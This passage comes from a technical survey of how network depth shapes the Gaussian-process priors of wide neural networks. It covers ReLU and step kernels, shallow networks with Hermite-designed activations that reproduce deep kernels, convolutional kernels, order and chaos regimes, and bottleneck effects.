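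The kernels themselves still differ. Geifman and colleagues note that deeper NTKs have a sharper peak at ρ = 1, like a Laplace kernel with a larger c. But the Laplace kernel, which has no layers, has the same function space as a ReLU network of any depth in this regime. Chen and Xu showed that replacing the distance |x − x′| in the Laplace kernel with |x − x′|^γ, where γ < 1, enlarges the RKHS, whereas adding more ReLU layers does not.

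### Which other activations behave like the ReLU?

*Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2025) extended the result to activations that are smooth everywhere except at zero. It depends on s, the order of the lowest-order derivative that jumps at zero, counting the function itself as order 0. The value of s is 0 for the step function, 1 for the ReLU, leaky ReLU and SELU, and 2 for CELU. If s is finite and at least 1, the RKHS of the NNGP kernel is the Sobolev space of order d/2 + s at every depth, and that of the NTK is the Sobolev space of order d/2 + s − 1. With random biases, this holds from the first hidden layer on. Without biases, it requires at least two hidden layers and an activation that is neither even nor odd.

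They also found that for ReLU networks with random biases and inputs in two or three dimensions, functions drawn from the limiting Gaussian process have essentially 3/2 derivatives of smoothness, again regardless of depth.

With polynomial activations, the function space does depend on depth. If the activation has degree m, a network with biases and L hidden layers gives all polynomials of degree up to m^L. For example, squaring gives polynomials up to degree 2 with one hidden layer, 4 with two and 8 with three. This is a weak case for depth, because one hidden layer with an activation of degree 8 gives the same space as three layers of squaring.

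The remaining case is activations that are smooth everywhere but not polynomials, such as tanh, GELU and SiLU. In networks with biases, the eigenvalues of their kernels are all positive and fall faster than any power of k. Holzmüller and Schölpple say it is unclear whether the RKHS changes with depth, since more precise results exist only for one hidden layer. This gap is considerable because many current networks use GELU or SiLU.

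### Step activations: a space that grows with every layer

With the step function, depth changes the rate at which the eigenvalues decay. After rescaling, one hidden layer gives κ(ρ) = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which near ρ = 1 is 1 − (√2/π)√t + …, where t = 1 − ρ. A second layer takes the square root of that √t term, giving a term in t^(1/4), and a third gives t^(1/8). In general ν = 1/2^L for L hidden layers, and by the theorem of Bietti and Bach the eigenvalues decay as k^(−d) for one hidden layer, k^(−d+1/2) for two and k^(−d+3/4) for three. Each additional layer therefore makes the function space larger. The exponent approaches −d + 1, which no kernel of this kind can reach because its total variance would be infinite.

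The effect on random functions shows at two inputs 0.01 radians apart. If the output has variance one, it typically differs between these inputs by 0.08 with one hidden layer of step units, 0.23 with two and 0.38 with three. For ReLU networks, the difference is about 0.01 at all three depths. A deep step network is therefore extremely rough, and each added layer makes it rougher. Bietti and Bach add that such networks are hard to train by gradient descent beyond the last layer, because the gradients with respect to the inner units vanish. This doesn't affect a strictly Bayesian network, whose posterior is defined without gradients.

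Deep and shallow step networks have priors with different spectra, but the difference could be due to depth or to the activation. The kernel exp(−c(1 − ρ)^γ) with γ = 1/2^L has the same decay as L layers of step units, although its definition involves no layers. To tell which is responsible, we need to know whether a network with one hidden layer can have such a kernel.

### One hidden layer with a designed activation

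On the sphere, a shallow network with ordinary hidden units can match a deep kernel exactly. Mercer's theorem alone does not guarantee this, because the features it provides for a deep kernel need not have the form of ordinary hidden units. For the NNGP kernel, the result follows from work by Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016). Simon, Anand and DeWeese (2022) showed the corresponding result for the NTK in *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel*.

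The construction uses the Hermite polynomials h₀(z) = 1, h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6 and so on. If z and z′ are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, then

E[h_j(z)h_k(z′)] = ρ^k if j = k, and 0 otherwise.

In a shallow network without biases whose activation is φ(z) = b₀h₀(z) + b₁h₁(z) + b₂h₂(z) + …, the cross terms in E[φ(z)φ(z′)] vanish, so the NNGP kernel is b₀² + b₁²ρ + b₂²ρ² + …. To obtain a desired kernel a₀ + a₁ρ + a₂ρ² + …, we can set b_k = ±√a_k, with any choice of signs. The NTK multiplies the k-th coefficient by k + 1, so there we set b_k = ±√(a_k/(k + 1)) instead.

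As an example, take the NNGP kernel of a ReLU network with two hidden layers. Expanding it in powers of ρ gives

R(R(ρ)) = 0.494 + 0.302ρ + 0.138ρ² + 0.029ρ³ + …

Taking square roots gives the activation for a single hidden layer:

φ(z) = 0.703 + 0.549h₁(z) + 0.371h₂(z) + 0.171h₃(z) + …

These four terms account for 96% of the variance. With the complete series, the infinitely wide shallow network has the same kernel as the infinitely wide ReLU network with two hidden layers, and therefore the same distribution over functions on the sphere. This means the two priors allow the same functions and have the same spectrum, and their posteriors converge at the same rate.

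The construction needs the coefficients a_k to be non-negative with a finite sum. Schoenberg proved in 1942 that every dot-product kernel valid on spheres of every dimension has such coefficients. The kernels of fully connected networks are of this kind because their formulas don't involve the input dimension. One hidden layer can therefore reproduce the kernel of any fully connected network on the sphere, including that of a deep step network.

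The converse is false, since Simon and colleagues proved that some dot-product kernels are possible only with exactly one nonlinear hidden layer. For the NNGP kernel, ρ³ is an example. Each nonlinear layer applies a power series of degree at least two with non-negative coefficients. No terms can cancel, so two such layers give degree at least four and cannot produce ρ³. In this setting, extra layers reduce the set of available priors.

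The match has two practical limitations. First, it requires all inputs to have the same length. The designed activation usually doesn't scale with its input as the ReLU does, so a match on one sphere need not hold on another. Adding one coordinate to each input can put any bounded dataset on a sphere without losing information. Second, the match is exact only at infinite width. Rare large values of z dominate the averages of the higher Hermite polynomials, so the number of units needed to estimate those averages accurately grows exponentially with the degree.

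Simon and colleagues tested the idea on finite networks. They first fitted fifth-degree polynomials to seven target kernels, three of them from deep networks, and built the corresponding shallow networks. At a width of 262,144 units, the measured NTKs were close to their targets. Polynomial activations generally made training diverge, so for the next test they used an activation that combined a shifted ReLU, a cosine and a linear term. They tuned it numerically so that the shallow network's NTK would imitate that of a ReLU network with four hidden layers.

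They trained this network on a wine-quality dataset with 800 training examples and 11 features. At width 4,096, its errors and accuracies closely followed those of the deep network throughout training. It also reached a low training error many times faster than an ordinary shallow ReLU network, and it outperformed the deep network when both had the same number of parameters. Results were similar on two other small datasets. On 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, it still imitated the deep network but no longer did so with fewer parameters. When they stopped normalising each input separately, the match stayed nearly perfect on the wine data, except in test error late in training, but it could be poor on another dataset.

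Another of their experiments shows the limits of reasoning from kernels. They trained networks on half of all 11-bit strings to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A ReLU network with four hidden layers got 29% of the test strings right, worse than guessing. Networks with one hidden layer and the activation 10 sin(6z) averaged 82%, and those with ½ sin(6z) got 100% in every run. The two sine networks have the same NTK up to a constant factor of 400, and kernel theory suggested about 75% for a kernel of this shape. According to the paper, explaining the perfect score will require ideas beyond the kernel regime.

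Simon and colleagues take these theorems to suggest that depth may not matter much in fully connected networks, while Bietti and Bach conclude that kernels are the wrong tool for understanding what depth does. The theorems are compatible with both views. They show that, in the infinite-width limit, any prior on the sphere that a deep fully connected network has can also be obtained from a shallow one with a suitable activation. Whether this carries over to real networks depends on how much of their behaviour the limit captures, which the theorems don't address.

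### Convolutional kernels: where depth changes the function space

All these equivalences assume that the kernel depends only on the dot product of the two full inputs. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, don't meet this condition. Each unit in their first layer receives only a small patch of neighbouring inputs, and units at different positions share the same weights. Their kernel therefore depends on a separate dot product for each patch.

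Take an input of four numbers, split into the patches (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), with dot products ρ₁ and ρ₂. One convolutional layer followed by a weighted sum over positions gives a kernel proportional to κ(ρ₁) + κ(ρ₂). Every function in its RKHS, and every draw from the prior, is a function of the first patch plus a function of the second. The product x₁x₃ isn't such a sum, and no such sum comes arbitrarily close to it. If a second layer squares the kernel, we get

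(κ(ρ₁) + κ(ρ₂))² = κ(ρ₁)² + κ(ρ₂)² + 2κ(ρ₁)κ(ρ₂).

The last term is the kernel of functions that depend on both patches jointly. The second layer therefore adds functions that the shallow prior did not allow. Changing the shallow network's activation could not add them. Larger patches could, but a single patch that covers the whole input makes the network fully connected, so it loses the advantage of small patches.

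*Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (Bietti, 2021) works this out for general signals and includes pooling layers, which average over neighbouring positions. One convolutional layer gives sums of functions of single patches. A quadratic kernel in the second layer adds interactions between pairs of patches, and a cubic one adds interactions among three. The patch size in the second layer limits how far apart the interacting patches can be.

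Interactions between patches improve accuracy on real images. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, a kernel with two nonlinear layers classified 87.9% of the test images correctly. Making the second layer linear, which leaves something close to a one-layer kernel, reduced this to 80.9%, while a quadratic second layer reached 86.9%. Adding a third layer barely helped, raising accuracy to 88.2%. A ten-layer kernel from earlier work also reached 88.2%, and two layers with larger patches reached 88.3%. So the benefit in these experiments came from letting patches interact at all, and two layers were enough for that.

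Bietti also derived error bounds for a target that sums one interaction function over all pairs of patches. With P positions per input and n observations, the bound is proportional to P^2.5/√n without pooling. With the best choice of pooling and patch size, it is proportional to 1/√n, provided that different patches are nearly uncorrelated. The improvement is very large for large images, but it comes from pooling and patch size, since all the architectures compared have two layers. These are upper bounds, and the actual errors may differ much less.

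Depth helps most when a target mixes different kinds of structure. *Eigenspace Restructuring* (Xiao, 2021) illustrates this with polynomials in ten inputs, x₀ to x₉. The product x₀x₈ has a low degree but involves distant inputs, while x₆x₇(x₆² − x₇²) has degree four and involves two neighbouring inputs. In high dimensions, a fully connected kernel on d inputs needs about d^r observations to learn a polynomial of degree r, however far apart the polynomial's inputs are. With d = 10, that is about 100 observations for x₀x₈ and 10,000 for the other polynomial. A shallow convolutional kernel learns short-range terms of high degree well but fails on long-range terms. A suitable deep convolutional kernel can learn both with roughly as many observations as a degree-two polynomial requires.

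Xiao proves that, in the high-dimensional limit, the difficulty of learning a term is the sum of a frequency index and a spatial index. The spatial index comes from the shortest tree of connections that joins the interacting inputs to the network's output. Depth and patch sizes shape this tree, so they determine which terms are easy to learn. Whatever the depth and patch sizes, terms that are both long-range and of high degree remain too hard to learn from any fixed amount of data.

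Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart (2022), in *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?*, computed the spectrum for deep ReLU networks whose patches don't overlap. The connections in such a network form a tree, so each unit depends only on the block of inputs below it. The eigenfunctions fall into sectors, one for each hidden layer, and each eigenfunction in layer ℓ's sector depends on a single block of that layer. If such a block has effective dimension d_ℓ, the NNGP eigenvalues in the sector decay as k^(−3−d_ℓ) and the NTK eigenvalues as k^(−1−d_ℓ). A block that covers the whole input of a fully connected network has effective dimension d − 1, which gives the same decay rates as Bietti and Bach, k^(−d−2) and k^(−d).

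Eigenvalues decay more slowly for small blocks and are therefore larger at high frequencies, so functions of a few neighbouring inputs are easier to learn. If the target depends only on one block, the error falls as n^(−β), with β at least of order 1/d_ℓ, even though the network has no prior information about which block matters. For a fully connected kernel, β is of order 1/d. In a network with 12 inputs in patches of three, which later layers join in pairs, the blocks have effective dimensions 2, 4 and 8, because each patch has unit norm and so loses a dimension. If β were exactly 1/d_ℓ, halving the error would take 4 times the data for a target that depends on a single patch, and 256 times for one that depends on the whole input.

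Cagnetta and colleagues then asked how well a deep convolutional network learns a function drawn from another such network with random weights. Learning is very slow in high dimensions, even though the learner has exactly the right prior. This prior is good for learning local functions, but functions drawn from it are almost never local. They have components in every sector, and the component for the whole input dominates the error when n is large, so the exponent is again of order 1/d.

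## How the kernel changes as layers are added

Kernels with the same RKHS can still give very different random functions, because the highest frequencies, which determine the RKHS, usually carry little of a random function's variance. Di Lillo and colleagues therefore study the whole spectrum. They scale the weights so that the output has variance one at every depth, then compute the share of this variance from each degree k of the spherical harmonics. In ReLU networks, these shares change a great deal with depth.

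### The ReLU kernel, layer by layer

Without biases, each ReLU layer turns the correlation ρ between two inputs of length one into R(ρ), by the formula given earlier. For perpendicular inputs, the first two layers raise the correlation from 0 to 0.318 and then 0.494, as before, and a third gives
R(0.494) = (0.870 + 2.087 × 0.494)/π ≈ 0.605

The correlation between orthogonal inputs reaches 0.87 after ten layers and 0.996 after a hundred. Opposite inputs have correlation 0 after one layer, then follow the same sequence one layer behind.

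Correlations rise because the ReLU's output is never negative. Even for two unrelated inputs, the activations in a layer have the same positive average. The next layer applies the same random weights to both sets of activations, so this shared average adds the same amount to both sums. The square of the average is 1/π of the mean squared activation, which gives the 0.318.

The angle between the two inputs falls from 90° to 71°, 60° and 53° over the first three layers. A small angle θ becomes about θ − θ²/(3π) in the next layer, so after many layers the angle is roughly 3π/L, whatever it was at the start. This is slow, since halving the angle requires doubling the number of layers.

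A random function with variance one typically differs between two inputs by √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between its values at those inputs. For perpendicular inputs, this difference is 1.17 with one hidden layer, 0.51 with ten and 0.085 with a hundred. A draw from the hundred-layer prior is therefore a random constant plus small variations. The RKHS is the same as for one hidden layer, so enough data can correct this bias toward flat functions, but the bias affects predictions when there are few data.

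The variations stay just as steep, however. For inputs very close together, the reduction in angle is negligible, and the variance of the gradient is the same at every depth. Di Lillo and colleagues attribute the combination of small variations and persistent gradients to isolated spikes. I think fine ripples are a better description, at least at infinite width. The gradient of a Gaussian process is Gaussian, and here it has the same variance at every point, so steep places can't be rare. The height and wavelength of the ripples shrink in proportion as depth increases.

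### Three regimes

Other activations behave differently, and the slope of the kernel at ρ = 1 largely determines how. Let κ be the kernel of one hidden layer, scaled so that κ(1) = 1. Its slope there is

κ′(1) = E[φ′(z)²]/E[φ(z)²],

where z is a standard Gaussian. With L hidden layers we apply κ L times, so by the chain rule the slope is κ′(1)^L. This is also the variance of the gradient in any one direction. On the sphere in three dimensions, the average of k(k + 1), weighted by each degree's share of the variance, is exactly 2κ′(1)^L.

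Di Lillo and colleagues call a network low-disorder if the slope is below one. GELU is in this group, and so is the bell-shaped activation exp(−z²/2), whose slope is 1/3. With the bell-shaped activation, perpendicular inputs have correlation 0.866 after one layer, 0.961 after two and 0.987 after three. As layers are added, functions drawn from the prior approach a constant exponentially fast, and their derivatives vanish.

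When the slope is exactly one, the network is in the sparse regime, which includes networks with ReLU and leaky ReLU activations. Draws again approach a constant as the depth L grows, but only at a polynomial rate, and the variance of their first derivatives stays the same at every depth. For smooth activations in this regime, the variance of the r-th derivative grows like L^(r−1).

A network is high-disorder when its slope is above one, as with tanh (about 1.18) and the squared ReLU (4/3). Functions drawn from its prior do not approach a constant as depth increases, and the variance of their derivatives grows exponentially.

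Rescaling an activation's input can move the activation to another regime. For exp(az), the kernel is κ(ρ) = exp(a²(ρ − 1)), whose slope at ρ = 1 is a², so the regime changes at a = 1. For cos(az), it changes at about a = 1.1.

Di Lillo and colleagues simulated networks of width 500 on the sphere in three dimensions. They estimated the lowest degree k at which the harmonics up to k account for a given share of the variance:

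| Hidden layers | ReLU, 99% | ReLU, 99.99% | tanh, 50% | tanh, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 4 | 36 | 3 | 15 |
| 40 | 3 | 48 | 15 | 135 |
| 60 | 2 | 52 | 77 | 547 |
| 80 | 1 | 59 | 399 | over 1,537 |

With 80 ReLU layers, a constant and a linear function account for 99% of the variance, but reaching 99.99% takes more frequencies than in a shallower network. For tanh, the median frequency grows about fivefold each of the last two times twenty layers are added, as expected from a slope of 1.18. Di Lillo and colleagues suggest that the low frequencies of ReLU networks make them less prone to overfitting, but this is a conjecture about training, and the networks here are untrained.

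### Order and chaos

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues had used the same slope eight years earlier, in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016). They allowed any variances for the weights and biases, and followed two inputs through a wide random network. In their tanh networks, the size of each layer's sums settles within about four layers, while the correlation between two inputs takes about twenty layers to settle. They call a network ordered if the slope at ρ = 1 is below one, so that nearby inputs converge, and chaotic if it is above one, so that nearby inputs separate.

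The phase depends on the scale of the weights as well as on the activation, so a tanh network can be in either one. At a fixed bias variance, small weights drive the correlation between any two inputs towards 1 as layers are added. Larger weights make it settle between 0 and 1, and very large weights bring that value close to 0.

Poole and colleagues also sent a circle of inputs through chaotic networks. Each layer stretches the curve by the square root of the slope, so its length grows exponentially with depth, and the activation keeps bending it, so it doesn't straighten out. They contrast this with a theorem that in a shallow network whose activation is bounded and never decreases, the length of the curve in the hidden layer is at most proportional to the width, whatever the weights. They conclude that no shallow network can efficiently compute such deep random functions.

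The conclusion is too broad, because the theorem excludes activations that go up and down. With the activation sin(ωz), the curve's length grows in proportion to ω at a fixed width. In the paper's experiment, shallow networks with up to 10,000 units still missed the high frequencies of a random target, but the experiment didn't include oscillating activations either.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, derived a limit on trainable depth from the slope. In the ordered phase, the distance of a correlation from its final value shrinks like exp(−ℓ/ξ) after ℓ layers, with ξ = −1/log κ′(1). A slope of 0.9 gives ξ ≈ 9.5 layers, and 0.99 gives about 100. At a slope of one, ξ is infinite. Squared gradients also change by a factor of κ′(1) per layer, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one.

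"Deep Information Propagation" trained networks of many depths on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and training succeeded only when the depth was not much larger than ξ. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, limits the trainable depth at any weight scale because it removes the point at which ξ is infinite. A strictly Bayesian network doesn't need training gradients, but its prior has a related problem. When the slope is far from one, a deep network's draws are either almost constant or close to noise.

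### Where the correlations settle

The slope at ρ = 1 shows whether inputs converge, but not the correlation they settle at if they don't. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proves that correlations decay to zero exponentially with depth if and only if the activation φ is nonlinear and its average E[φ(z)] is zero. A deep random network's outputs at different inputs are then almost independent. The theorem assumes that the network has no biases and that the inputs have equal length, with none a multiple of another.

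The proof uses the fact that κ is a power series in ρ with non-negative coefficients, so its graph bends upwards between 0 and 1. The graph ends at (1, 1). If the slope there is at most one, the graph lies above the diagonal everywhere else, and every layer raises the correlation towards 1. If the slope is above one, the graph crosses the diagonal at exactly one other point b, with 0 ≤ b < 1, and all correlations other than ±1 move towards b. Since κ(0) = E[φ(z)]²/E[φ(z)²], b is zero only if the average activation is zero.

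Tanh is an odd function, so its average is zero. Each tanh layer multiplies correlations near zero by about 0.93. The squared ReLU has a positive average, and its correlations settle at about 0.38. A very deep squared-ReLU network gives a random constant with about 38% of the variance, plus nearly independent noise at every input.

Subtracting the ReLU's average, 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, raises the slope at ρ = 1 from 1 to 1.47. Two inputs with correlation 0.5 then have correlations of 0.43, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.23 after one to four layers. With the ordinary ReLU, they are 0.61, 0.68, 0.74 and 0.78. Shifting the activation down by 0.4 is therefore enough to change the deep prior from almost constant functions to almost pure noise.

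These calculations let the width go to infinity before the depth. At finite width, the outputs have further dependences of order one over the width. Dunbar and Aaronson estimate that making these as small as the correlations requires a width that grows exponentially with depth. *The Neural Covariance SDE* (2022) shows that if depth and width grow together, small random fluctuations accumulate from layer to layer, so the covariance stays random and there is no single kernel to follow.

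### Level sets and fluctuations

The slope also determines the geometry of the sets on which a random function takes a given value u. The case u = 0 is of practical interest, because a classifier that uses the sign of the output changes its answer there. On the sphere in three dimensions, these sets are curves if the kernel is smooth enough, as it is for the ReLU and tanh. By a formula of Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025), in *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, their expected total length is

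2π κ′(1)^(L/2) exp(−u²/2).

For ReLU networks, the expected length of the zero set (the level set at u = 0) is 2π at every depth, the length of the equator. It is 2.3 times that length for ten tanh layers, about 700 times for eighty, and 1/243 of it for ten layers of the bell-shaped activation. In very deep ReLU networks, the length varies a lot between draws. Most draws never cross zero, because the random constant is much larger than the function's variation around it, and the few that do have very long zero sets.

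With step activations, the level sets are fractals. A smooth curve has Hausdorff dimension 1 and a patch of the surface has dimension 2. With positive probability, the level sets of a network with L hidden layers have dimension 2 − 1/2^L, which is 1.5 for one layer, 1.75 for two and 1.875 for three. The same group notes that Gaussian processes whose kernel is the ReLU NTK also have fractal level sets.

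Di Lillo, Maini and Marinucci (2026), in *Phase Transitions in the Fluctuations of Functionals of Random Neural Networks*, took a function drawn from the prior, subtracted its average over the sphere and rescaled the result to variance one. In the low-disorder regime, the rescaled function converges to one fixed type of random function, so further layers only shrink the original function's variation around its average. In the sparse regime, and in the high-disorder regime when the average activation is zero, the rescaled function's values at different points become less and less correlated. For the ReLU, these correlations shrink in proportion to 1/L, where L is the depth.

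They then studied how a nonlinear summary of the remainder varies between draws, such as the area where it exceeds a nonzero level. For very deep ReLU networks, this area has a Gaussian distribution on the sphere in three dimensions, but a non-Gaussian one on spheres in four or more. In three dimensions, the area is effectively a sum of many nearly independent patches, while in higher dimensions the weak correlations between distant points dominate. The prior over functions is still a Gaussian process at every depth, even when the area's distribution is non-Gaussian.

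### Classifiers from infinitely deep kernels

An infinitely deep kernel can still be useful for classification, even when its predictions are nearly constant. If correlations tend to zero, the predicted value at almost every new input does too, and if they tend to one, the prediction hardly depends on the input. A classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, needs only the sign of the prediction. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022) showed in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* that this sign can remain informative while the prediction itself shrinks to zero. They studied the NTK without biases, took the width to infinity before the depth, and restricted the inputs to the part of the sphere where all coordinates are non-negative.

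The infinitely deep classifier's behavior depends on the averages of φ(z) and its derivative φ′(z). If both are zero, the classifier copies the label of the nearest training example. If the average of φ is not zero, it generally gives every input the label of the larger class. The proof covers the ReLU, but leaves open whether this holds for every activation with a slope of exactly one. If only the average of φ is zero, the classifier takes a vote in which a training example at distance r has weight 1/r^α, up to a bounded factor.

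An example shows where this power of the distance comes from. The activation (h₁(z) + h₃(z))/√2, built from the Hermite polynomials used earlier, has the kernel κ(ρ) = (ρ + ρ³)/2, with slope 2 at ρ = 1 and slope ½ at ρ = 0. Two inputs at a small distance r have correlation about 1 − r²/2. Each layer doubles the gap between the correlation and 1 until the gap is no longer small, which takes about log₂(1/r²) layers. Each later layer then roughly halves the correlation, so after L layers it is about 2^(−L)/r², up to a bounded factor. The factor 2^(−L) is the same for all training examples, so it doesn't affect the sign of the vote, and the weights are effectively 1/r². The NTK has the same exponent.

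In general, α = −2 log κ′(0)/log κ′(1). If α equals the dimension of the surface on which the data lie, the classifier is Bayes optimal, meaning that its error rate approaches the lowest possible as the number of training examples grows. If α is larger than the dimension, the classifier behaves like a nearest-neighbour rule, and if α is smaller, it behaves like a majority vote. The activation in the example is optimal for a two-dimensional surface. For tanh, α is about 0.88, which is too small for data of any dimension.

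Radhakrishnan and colleagues present this as a benefit of depth, since infinitely deep networks are optimal with a well-chosen activation but not with ReLU. It is weak evidence that depth is necessary, because their proof relies on a 1998 result by Devroye, Györfi and Krzyżak about votes weighted by 1/r^α, which doesn't involve neural networks. The error of such classifiers also approaches the optimum only logarithmically, so the guarantee may mean little for realistic amounts of data.

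### Can one hidden layer copy these kernels?

With the designed activations described earlier, one infinitely wide hidden layer can have the same kernel on the sphere as a network of any finite depth. It then also has the same level sets and fluctuations.

For example, two layers of the cubic activation above have the same kernel as one hidden layer with the activation

φ(z) = (2h₁(z) + √5 h₃(z) + √3 h₅(z) + √3 h₇(z) + h₉(z))/4.

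A constant accounts for 87% of the mean squared activation in the shallow copy of a ten-layer ReLU network. An ordinary shallow ReLU network with a large random output bias also gives nearly constant functions, but it cannot reproduce the fine ripples, because the bias lowers the variance of the gradient along with the height of the variations. Reproducing them requires an activation that oscillates more.

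The infinite-depth limit is not a useful prior for a shallower network to reproduce. In the low-disorder and sparse regimes, the limit is a random constant function, which an output bias alone can produce. In the high-disorder regime, the correlation between the outputs for two inputs drops from 1 to b as soon as the inputs differ, and no network with continuous activations and finitely many layers has a kernel with this discontinuity.

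Each cubic layer triples the degree of the kernel, so a shallow network needs an activation of degree 3¹⁰ = 59,049 to copy ten layers. The width that the construction needs grows exponentially with the degree, so no realistic shallow network could approximate this kernel that way. The deep network also needs a large width to stay close to its limit, but it gets the high degree by applying the same cubic polynomial ten times.

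## Narrow and finite-width layers: heavy tails, linked outputs and learned features

A narrow layer, unlike an infinitely wide one, gives a different kernel for each draw of its weights. The prior is then a mixture of Gaussian processes, one for each possible state of the narrow layer.

### Why a random kernel gives a sharper peak and heavier tails

Once we fix the narrow layer, the output f at a single input is Gaussian with mean zero and some variance V, but V differs between draws of that layer. For example, V might be ½ or 3/2 with equal probability, so that it averages 1. The density of f at zero is then 0.45, compared with 0.40 for a standard Gaussian, because outputs with V = ½ cluster near zero. Values beyond ±4 are about nine times as likely as under a standard Gaussian, and nearly all of them come from draws with V = 3/2. The kurtosis (the fourth moment divided by the squared variance)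 rises from the Gaussian value of 3 to 3.75.

Pleiss and Cunningham derive both effects from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. For a fixed V, the density of f at zero is 1/√(2πV), which is convex in V. Therefore

E[1/√(2πV)] ≥ 1/√(2πE[V]),

and the right side is the peak of a Gaussian with the same overall variance. For the tails, the same step gives

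E[exp(tf)] = E[exp(t²V/2)] ≥ exp(t²E[V]/2),

and it also works for each even moment from the fourth on. The kurtosis is exactly 3(1 + Var(V)/E[V]²).

Their theorems apply to deep GPs and ordinary networks of any depth, and to the outputs at several inputs together. The joint density at zero and every even moment of any weighted sum of the outputs are at least as large as for a Gaussian with the same covariance. Equality can hold for a single output. A stationary kernel, such as the squared-exponential, depends only on the difference between its inputs, so it gives the same variance everywhere. If the last layer has such a kernel, V is constant and a single output is exactly Gaussian. The heavy tails then appear only in combinations such as f(2) − f(0), whose kurtosis was 5.06 in the earlier example.

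Each further random layer adds another gap of this kind. In a deep GP of depth three, f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), averaging the last layer's kernel over f₂ while keeping f₁ random gives a deep GP of depth two with the same covariance and lighter tails. Averaging over f₁ as well gives an ordinary GP, with even lighter tails. In the numerical example, a second independent factor of ½ or 3/2 leaves the average variance at 1 but raises the kurtosis from 3.75 to 4.69.

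Increasing width has the opposite effect and makes the tails lighter. Pleiss and Cunningham add m independent copies of a deep GP and divide by √m, which keeps the covariance fixed. The variance V becomes an average of m independent values, so the amount by which the kurtosis exceeds 3 is divided by m. With ten copies, a kurtosis of 3.75 falls to 3.075.

Both comparisons hold the covariance fixed, but adding a layer usually changes it too. Pleiss and Cunningham show that the two effects are largely separable, since a deep GP of depth two and any width can reproduce most kernels that depend only on distance. But if all the layers are stationary, the covariance between two outputs is never negative, whereas an ordinary stationary GP can have negative covariances. This is because the outer kernel can be written as a sum of waves cos(ωd), where d is the difference between the two values of the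 inner function. Since d is Gaussian with some variance s, each wave averages to exp(−ω²s/2), which is positive.

### How a bottleneck links two outputs

The outputs of a wide network are independent, so data about one provide no information about another, but a bottleneck makes them dependent. Agrawal and colleagues calculated the strength of this dependence for a ReLU network with one bottleneck of H units between infinitely wide layers.

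Without biases or noise, and at a single input, the calculation is short. Let φ(z) = √2 max(0, z) be the rescaled ReLU, and scale the weights so that the sums entering the bottleneck are independent standard Gaussians z₁, …, z_H. Once we fix these sums, the two outputs are independent Gaussians with the same variance,

V = (φ(z₁)² + … + φ(z_H)²)/H.

The wide layers above the bottleneck don't change V. Each φ(zᵢ)² is zero half the time and 2zᵢ² otherwise, so its mean is 1, its mean square is 6 and its variance is 5. V therefore has mean 1 and variance 5/H.

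The outputs themselves are uncorrelated at any H, because their signs are independent. Their squares have covariance Var(V) = 5/H, since a large V makes both outputs large. The variance of each squared output is 3E[V²] − 1 = 2 + 15/H. Dividing the two gives the correlation between the squares:

(5/H)/(2 + 15/H) = 5/(15 + 2H)

At one input, the calculation extends to several bottlenecks of equal width, since each multiplies the variance by another independent factor.

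| Width H | One bottleneck | Two bottlenecks | Three bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The correlation can't exceed one third, but this understates how strongly the two outputs can depend on each other. A single bottleneck unit is off in half of all draws, which makes both outputs exactly zero. If the first output is 3, the expected square of the second rises from 1 to about 5.2, whereas in a wide network it would stay at 1.

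If we take the first output at one input and the second at another, the correlation also depends on the angle between the two inputs as represented in the bottleneck. It falls from 5/(15 + 2H) at angle zero to zero at a right angle, and reaches −1/(15 + 2H) for opposite inputs, since a unit that is on for one is off for the other. Agrawal and colleagues checked the general formula, which includes biases and noise, against a million simulated draws at each width from 1 to 10 and found close agreement. In their simulations of networks with eleven hidden layers and up to three bottlenecks, extra bottlenecks strengthened the correlation for widths of two or more, as in the table.

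With a stationary kernel above the bottleneck, V is constant and the correlation between the squares is zero at every width. The outputs are still dependent, because the same inner function determines how far apart two inputs lie for both outputs. In the earlier deep GP of two squared-exponential layers with width 1, for example, the squared changes of two outputs between the inputs 0 and 2 have a correlation of 0.17. Agrawal and colleagues note that deep GPs with this kernel have worked well for predicting several related quantities, although the correlation they calculate is zero.

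A bottleneck also changes the infinite-depth limit of ReLU networks, whose draws would otherwise become constant on a sphere. Suppose more and more wide layers without biases follow the bottleneck. With the bottleneck fixed, the correlation between outputs at any two inputs still tends to 1, but the output variance V(x) continues to depend on the input x. The draw therefore approaches ε√V(x), where ε is a single Gaussian number, so it still varies with the input however many layers are added. With biases, Agrawal and colleagues found that this dependence remains only if the weight variance is above the value that would keep the output variance constant in a network without biases. For tanh networks, the bottleneck makes no difference in this limit.

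### A posterior that averages over kernels

The randomness of the kernel matters most once there are data. In a deep GP of depth two, each inner function f₁ defines a kernel k₂(f₁(x), f₁(x′)). For a fixed f₁, prediction is ordinary GP prediction, and the posterior mean is a weighted sum of this kernel at the training inputs. Pleiss and Cunningham write the full posterior mean as

E[α₁k₂(f₁(x₁), f₁(x)) + … + α_n k₂(f₁(x_n), f₁(x))],

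where the average is over inner functions drawn from their posterior, and the coefficients αᵢ depend on f₁ and the data. The prediction therefore averages functions from many different RKHSs, and the observed values determine how much each one counts.

An example with two observations shows the reweighting. Suppose half of all inner functions give two outputs, each with variance one, a correlation of 0.9, and the other half give them a correlation of 0.1. If we observe 1 and −1, the odds become about 3,200 to 1 in favour of the low correlation. If we observe 1 and 1, they become 3.3 to 1 in favour of the high one.

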